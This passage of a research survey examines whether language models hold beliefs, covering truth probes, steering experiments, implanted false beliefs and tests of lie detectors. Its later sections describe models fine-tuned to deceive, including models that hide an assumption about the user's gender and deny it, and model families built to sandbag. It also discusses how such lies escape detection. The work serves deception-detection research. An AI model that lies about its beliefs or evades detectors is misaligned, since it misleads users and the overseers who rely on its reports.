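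*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. In the prompt, you are leaving the house in the rain, want to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella, and its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" lies far towards the true end of the truth direction. The experimenter then pushes that activation towards the false end and asks again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers at least some protection, this is evidence that it had been using the representation as a belief.

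A real version would be harder to run. The prompt doesn't contain the sentence about umbrellas, so the experimenter would have to find out where, if anywhere, the model represents that fact while answering. The push might also weaken the association between umbrellas and rain without affecting any belief. To rule this out, the experimenter could ask the model what people carry on wet days and check whether it still names umbrellas. The uncle's reversed share tips fail the standard of use, because he doesn't act on them.

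All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They do not say how to weigh the standards against each other. Simply adding up the scores would probably be wrong, because the uncle's reversed tips could be perfectly accurate and coherent, and work for every share on the market, without being his beliefs. It seems that a system must use a representation at least to some degree for it to count as a belief.

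### Comparison with Harding's criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein match accuracy to Harding's information criterion, though the match is only close. A probe trained on labels can learn to reverse a signal that is always wrong, so high accuracy and high information are nearly the same thing on the subjects it was trained on. But if the signal changes sign on a new subject, the activations still carry all the information while the probe gets every answer wrong.

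The two versions of the use standard differ more. Changing a representation of grammatical number should have a predictable effect on the next verb, but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they write opposite things. In the umbrella case, the experimenter can predict the change only by assuming that the model aims to keep you dry. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nobody yet understands a model's overall procedure well enough to devise a general test. Yetman objects that the standard is also imprecise, and would use the conditions about robust behaviour and causal role to make it more precise. Those conditions would make the standard easier to test, but they don't specify which causal roles belong to a belief, and a representation of grammatical number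 can meet them too.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion, that misrepresentation be possible, redundant because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value. They are right once we know that the representation is about truth. Until then, the criterion still matters, because an apparent error about truth may be a correct record of common opinion. We can't use accuracy to distinguish these cases, since researchers measure it on statements where they expect truth and the model's beliefs to agree.

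### Doubts about accuracy and uniformity

Choosing a probe by accuracy may therefore hide a model's systematic false beliefs. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 out of 100 test statements. A probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will score 90 per cent, while a probe that tracks textbook claims may score 100 per cent. A researcher who chooses by accuracy will then pick the second probe. Herrmann and Levinstein describe true beliefs as a "pragmatic starting point" and expect researchers to look for false ones after finding a method that works on true ones. If the test contains only very easy statements, the model will make few mistakes and the two probes will score almost the same. The researcher then has to assume uniformity, meaning that the chosen probe still reads the same thing on harder statements, where the model's mistakes are.

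Uniformity is the standard that least clearly describes the model itself. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, meant to ensure that a representation is useful "for us". They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They also say that what counts as uniform depends on the available techniques. For instance, probes seem to work better on complex sentences at later layers. If researchers learned to predict the right layer for each sentence, the scheme as a whole would count as uniform. A model could therefore come to meet the standard without any change to its weights, because someone had invented a better decoder. That would be strange for a definition of belief, but it is acceptable in a guide to when talk of belief is useful.

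Uniformity can still be partly a fact about the model. A probe may find the same direction for cities and plants while the model's later layers process the two differently. One could test this by using the direction learned from cities to alter activations for statements about plants, then checking whether the model's answers change as they should. A positive result would mean that the model uses the direction in the same way for both subjects, which is the kind of uniformity that the defence of accuracy requires.

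### Attributing belief from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside the model partly because models could do so little at the time. Models now work as agents that search the web, write and run programs and pursue a task through many steps, so there is much more behaviour to interpret. This strengthens the case for a rival view, interpretationism, which goes back to Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. On this view the internal mechanism doesn't matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to a simulated character, run by a language model, that had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and acted on it.

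Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the view into a measurement. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For decision j, the probability of a "yes" is given by

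logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and βⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The two constants fix how much belief the model needs before it acts and how sharply it switches. With β = 4 and α = 2.77, for example, the switch comes at z = 1/3. The model says "yes" 94 per cent of the time when z is .5, and 6 per cent of the time when z is .2.

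To test the assumption, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability answers alone and used it to predict the model's decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and they remained accurate for question types and subject areas not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also responded differently to equivalent questions, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to take the same decision without one. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

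These results weaken the claim that behaviour is too limited to reveal belief. They also bear on whether models are disposed to act in stable enough ways to have beliefs, a question Goldstein and Levinstein left open in 2024. But the evidence comes from single decisions, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. Wilder also points out in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. The single number z counts as a belief only because the formula requires it to affect decisions roughly as a rational agent's belief would. Coherence therefore matters on both views, though Smolin and Wilder look for it in the model's answers and Herrmann and Levinstein in the activations.

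The risk of deception is a better reason for looking inside a model, and it still applies. The bets in Smolin and Wilder's questions were hypothetical and gave the models no reason to be honest. A model that told the same lie in all 16 answers would fit the formula very well, with z equal to the belief it was pretending to have. Long tasks could help, because it is difficult to act on a lie for hours. An agent might report that its program works and then keep repairing it, which would reveal what it really believes, just as the uncle's purchases reveal what he really expects. If nothing an agent did revealed the lie, an interpretationist would have no grounds for saying that it believed anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein could still hope to find the real belief in the model's activations if the model used that belief for something, such as deciding which lie to tell.

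### Whether beliefs must be stable over time

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at a single moment and leave open how its beliefs should change over time. Long tasks also make this question harder to set aside. We expect people's beliefs to stay much the same from day to day and to change for good reasons. The standard account of rational change is conditionalisation, under which one's new confidence in A after learning E should equal one's old confidence in A given E, or P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). Herrmann and Levinstein suggested that some stability within a conversation might be a fair requirement. They postponed the question because philosophers disagree about such rules and because nobody had yet made sophisticated attempts to use probes to compare a model's beliefs at different times.

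Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, have since made such comparisons. They fitted a linear probe to Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's readings, which suggested that the probe was tracking the expected answer instead of the true one. They added opposite-day prompts to the training data and obtained a more robust direction. Then they replayed a scripted conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still scored true answers above false ones on general questions, but the order reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed as well: its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent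 to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional, had much less effect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which attributes beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, also warns that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. But the results would also fit a model whose beliefs did change, since a gullible listener would side with whoever spoke last and ignore a story labelled as fiction. The direction may also have stopped tracking truth on these topics. Lampinen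 and colleagues took their readings after the answer had appeared, so they could not easily check whether the model was using the representation.

Some change is desirable, because a model should revise its view as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to a particular run of a model rather than to the model in general. A standard for stability would have to permit this kind of change but not a reversal caused only by a change of role. Late in a long task, researchers could at least repeat their tests of accuracy and use on statements about the task itself, since these are the readings that Lampinen and colleagues found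 to reverse.

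## How interpretability researchers have answered and tested the standards

Researchers were already working on the negation problem when Herrmann and Levinstein published their standards in 2024. In later studies, researchers tested the standards directly or tried to find out what a model believes so they could check a probe against those beliefs.

### Negation and the geometry of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to Levinstein and Herrmann's results with cleaner data. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added versions with "not", "and" and "or". They trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements with more than 95 per cent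 accuracy, which is some evidence of uniformity.

They also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B predicts "France", which makes the statement false. Truth and probability are therefore negatively correlated for negated statements about cities (r = −.63). Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so a probe that classifies them correctly must be using something other than probability.

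To test whether the model uses the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labelled examples and asked it to label a new statement about a Spanish word TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages .6 after true statements and −.4 after false ones. An effect of .85 means that the intervention closes 85 per cent of this gap, raising the average for false statements from −.4 to .45.

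| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
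| Cities and their negations | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe. The difference of means is the average activation on true statements minus the average activation on false ones. The three methods tested classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the effects of their truth directions ranged from .13 to .97. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction the model relies on.

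The last row makes this test harder to interpret, because the direction learned from likely text is bad at classifying truth, yet it changed many of the answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at .95 for affirmative Spanish statements. The interventions may have made a statement seem more plausible without making it seem true. Repeating them on negated statements would help separate plausibility from truth. The model also only had to label a statement, whereas the umbrella example involves relying on one to decide what to do.

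Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect models to use a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model quickly memorised individual facts, and over a longer period it learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later tokens. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

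In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark had noticed that statements about cities and their negations could separate along roughly perpendicular directions. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, took Levinstein and Herrmann's negation result as the problem to solve, and explained it by two directions that combine. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

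τ · g + τ · p · q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose sign flips under negation. Affirmative statements separate along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. A linear probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn something close to g + q. How well it separates negated statements depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If g and q are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If g has length 3, q has length 4 and they are perpendicular, it is −7, compared with 25 for affirmative statements. The probe then tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true, though by a smaller margin than it classifies affirmative statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes showed this pattern on negated facts, but the match is only suggestive because those probes were small neural networks, not linear probes.

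By the same arithmetic, training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should fix the problem, because q cancels out and leaves g. A few hundred negations among thousands of affirmative sentences would leave most of q in place, which may be why Levinstein and Herrmann's wider training helped so little.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families. Their classifier, which learns both, reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. In 52 scenarios where LLaMA3-8B-Instruct either lied or answered honestly, it classified 95 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression and 73 per cent for CCS. A later version of the work gives 93.8 per cent. These results answer the complaint about "not", but they do not show whether g is a feature that the model uses or a mixture of narrower features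 that happens to work on the sentences tested. A single direction also does not capture everything. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of .938 for a single truth axis and .989 for a full linear probe.

### Testing all four standards at once

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior. Coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single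 heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, which identifies beliefs by the role they play.

Their test of accuracy matches the standard closely, but their tests of the other three match more loosely. On use, steering can reliably change behaviour without having the effect that a change of belief would have. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets. If a probe is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the statements it gives a value of .8 are true. Its values can then be used as probabilities, but they may still be incoherent. A probe could give .5 to every affirmative statement, half of which are true, and correctly give 1 or 0 to every negated one. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its values for a statement and its negation would always add up to 1.5 or .5 instead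 of 1. Performance across datasets is closer to a measure of uniformity than of coherence.

The result on uniformity is also ambiguous. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that the directions for different tasks are perpendicular. This may not be a failure of uniformity, because perpendicular directions do not rule out a shared one: g + q and g − q are perpendicular whenever g and q are equally long, yet g still separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. Conversely, a probe that works across subjects does not show that the model has a shared truth direction, which is a problem for Mendozza and Søgaard. If a model had ten unrelated, perpendicular truth directions for ten subjects, their average would still point partly towards "true" in every subject, and a probe trained on all ten could find it. The probe's consistency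 would then come partly from its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein could accept such a probe as a useful decoder, but it would give little reason to trust readings on an eleventh subject.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) extends the standards from representations of truth to representations of emotion in language models, and finds that they transfer unevenly. The use standard transfers well because altering a representation of emotion systematically changes the model's behaviour, but the accuracy standard does not, because there is no fact that an emotion gets right or wrong in the way a belief does.

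### Whose view a probe follows

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes flag false answers that a model gives in character, such as a flat-earther's claim that the Earth is flat. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. This gave 8,916 answers, half of them honest. They define a model's "default belief" as the answer that the assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Any answer that contradicts it counts as a lie, even if the persona would believe it, because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

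The first test is too easy, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona prompt. They then built three further datasets in which truth conflicts with something it usually accompanies:

- Likelihood: earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely.
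- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but may not say so.
- Compliance: the model must answer in square brackets, and the correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama for some of the probes. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

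| Training data | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements and negations | .628 | .607 | .982 | .621 | .070 |
| The same statements in a chat | .899 | .885 | 1.000 | .791 | .105 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | .941 | .819 | .720 | .640 | .393 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | .906 | .901 | .639 | 1.000 | .032 |
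| Replies to "Did you lie?" | .901 | .328 | 1.000 | .993 | .141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | .980 | .976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row shows a probe of the kind that Marks, Tegmark and Bürger developed. Bürger is also a lead author on the persona study. Balancing affirmative and negated statements had removed one confusion, but the probe still ranked answers almost entirely by whether they followed the instructions.

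The other columns suggest that the probe in the fifth row was not tracking the persona's beliefs, or beliefs the model had adopted from the persona. On Llama, it seems to have tracked compliance, since it was almost perfect when a character merely held a false belief but failed badly when the false answer obeyed an instruction. On Gemma 4, the probe passed all three of the special tests and still scored .171 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so some further confusion remains unidentified.

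Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the chat statements and on questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Its perfect scores on the special tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood. The .976 on personas is more impressive, but it cannot show whether the probe reads truth or the assistant's view. The team discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the two coincide throughout the data. They cite both of the philosophers' papers, and their special datasets apply the earlier argument about labels by excluding rival properties one at a time. They test accuracy across contexts but do not test use.

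*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also applied truth probes to personas, but supplied the false statements in the user's message, which makes it harder to know whether the model would have made those statements itself.

### False beliefs that researchers implant

To distinguish what is true from what the model believes, researchers need statements that the model sincerely gets wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such statements by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents describing a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared this method with putting the claim in the prompt and with editing the weights directly.

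Slocum and colleagues name Herrmann and Levinstein among their inspirations but use three different tests. The first, generality, is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. For example, a model that accepts the claim about cakes should rely on it when writing code for a smart oven. The second, robustness, is whether the belief survives challenge, which adds something like the stability that Herrmann and Levinstein had set aside. The third compares the model's internal representation of the claim with its representations of known truths. The tests cannot require accuracy, because the beliefs are deliberately false.

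Models fine-tuned on documents often passed the first two tests. They kept most of the false claims even after a warning that their training had included something false, and through a four-turn debate. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law behaved incoherently. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

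A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. This is evidence that such a probe can track what a model has come to accept, even when it is false. But the probe gave similar readings for claims that were only in the prompt, which models often abandoned under pressure, so its readings did not distinguish a firm belief from a temporary assumption.

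Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell the false claims from the true ones, each time testing on a claim left out of training. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented news from after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a claim this way does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because one of the probes partly responded to how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

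### Lies told by models with known beliefs

When a model has no reason to lie, researchers can often learn what it believes by asking it. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially in the most capable models. Lie detectors are meant for cases where a model does have a reason to lie, and testing one requires examples in which researchers already know that the model believes the opposite of what it wrote.

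*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, argues that we lack such examples. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, or it may have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. To find out, one would have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour depends on what the model takes Alice to believe. The researchers cite Levinstein and Herrmann for earlier discussion of these problems. Nobody can measure a detector's accuracy without reliable labels for what the model believed, and the researchers address this prior problem rather than propose a replacement for the four standards.

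Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to supply the labels for *Did you lie?*. They first surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The creators of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

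The team then trained 13 models of its own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. Some of the 13 assume that the user is a woman, use that assumption in their answers, and deny knowing the user's gender when asked. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The team kept only answers whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because training had also shaped the reasoning, the team checked for the belief in new situations, where the models with a gender secret acted on it in 60 per cent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent for Qwen 3.6. Some of the questions in this check could reasonably be answered without the belief.

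Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores .5. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a median score of .85 on lies that a prompt requested, but scored .52 on the trained models. The probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" fell from .81 to .65, and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions fell from .85 to .50. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored .82.

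The collapse is partly due to the detectors' thresholds. The first probe's AUROC fell less far, from .91 to .75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But the team had set the probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. A detector that catches only 5 per cent of lies, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest answers, has a balanced accuracy of .52. A threshold chosen for a particular model could do better, but choosing it would require labelled lies from that model.

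Training was only one of the causes. When the team used prompts to give the original models the same gender secret, the first probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they probably could not detect this kind of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe scored .85 on the prompted version, so it is the one that fine-tuning seems to have damaged.

The judge's success is hard to interpret because the team had selected answers in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave an advantage to a judge that reads the reasoning. The team acknowledges a circularity, since showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, and the test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. In an appendix, the team cites the forum version of Levinstein and Herrmann's critique on the difficulty of eliciting beliefs. Even so, the team's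 checks resemble the later standards of use and uniformity, applied to reasoning and behaviour instead of activations.

Implanting a belief through training does not avoid the circularity. The researcher knows what the documents taught, but Slocum and colleagues still had to test whether the model had accepted it, and it often had not accepted the least plausible claims. The 13 models were also not trained to evade any detector, so their lies may be easier to catch than those of a model that was.
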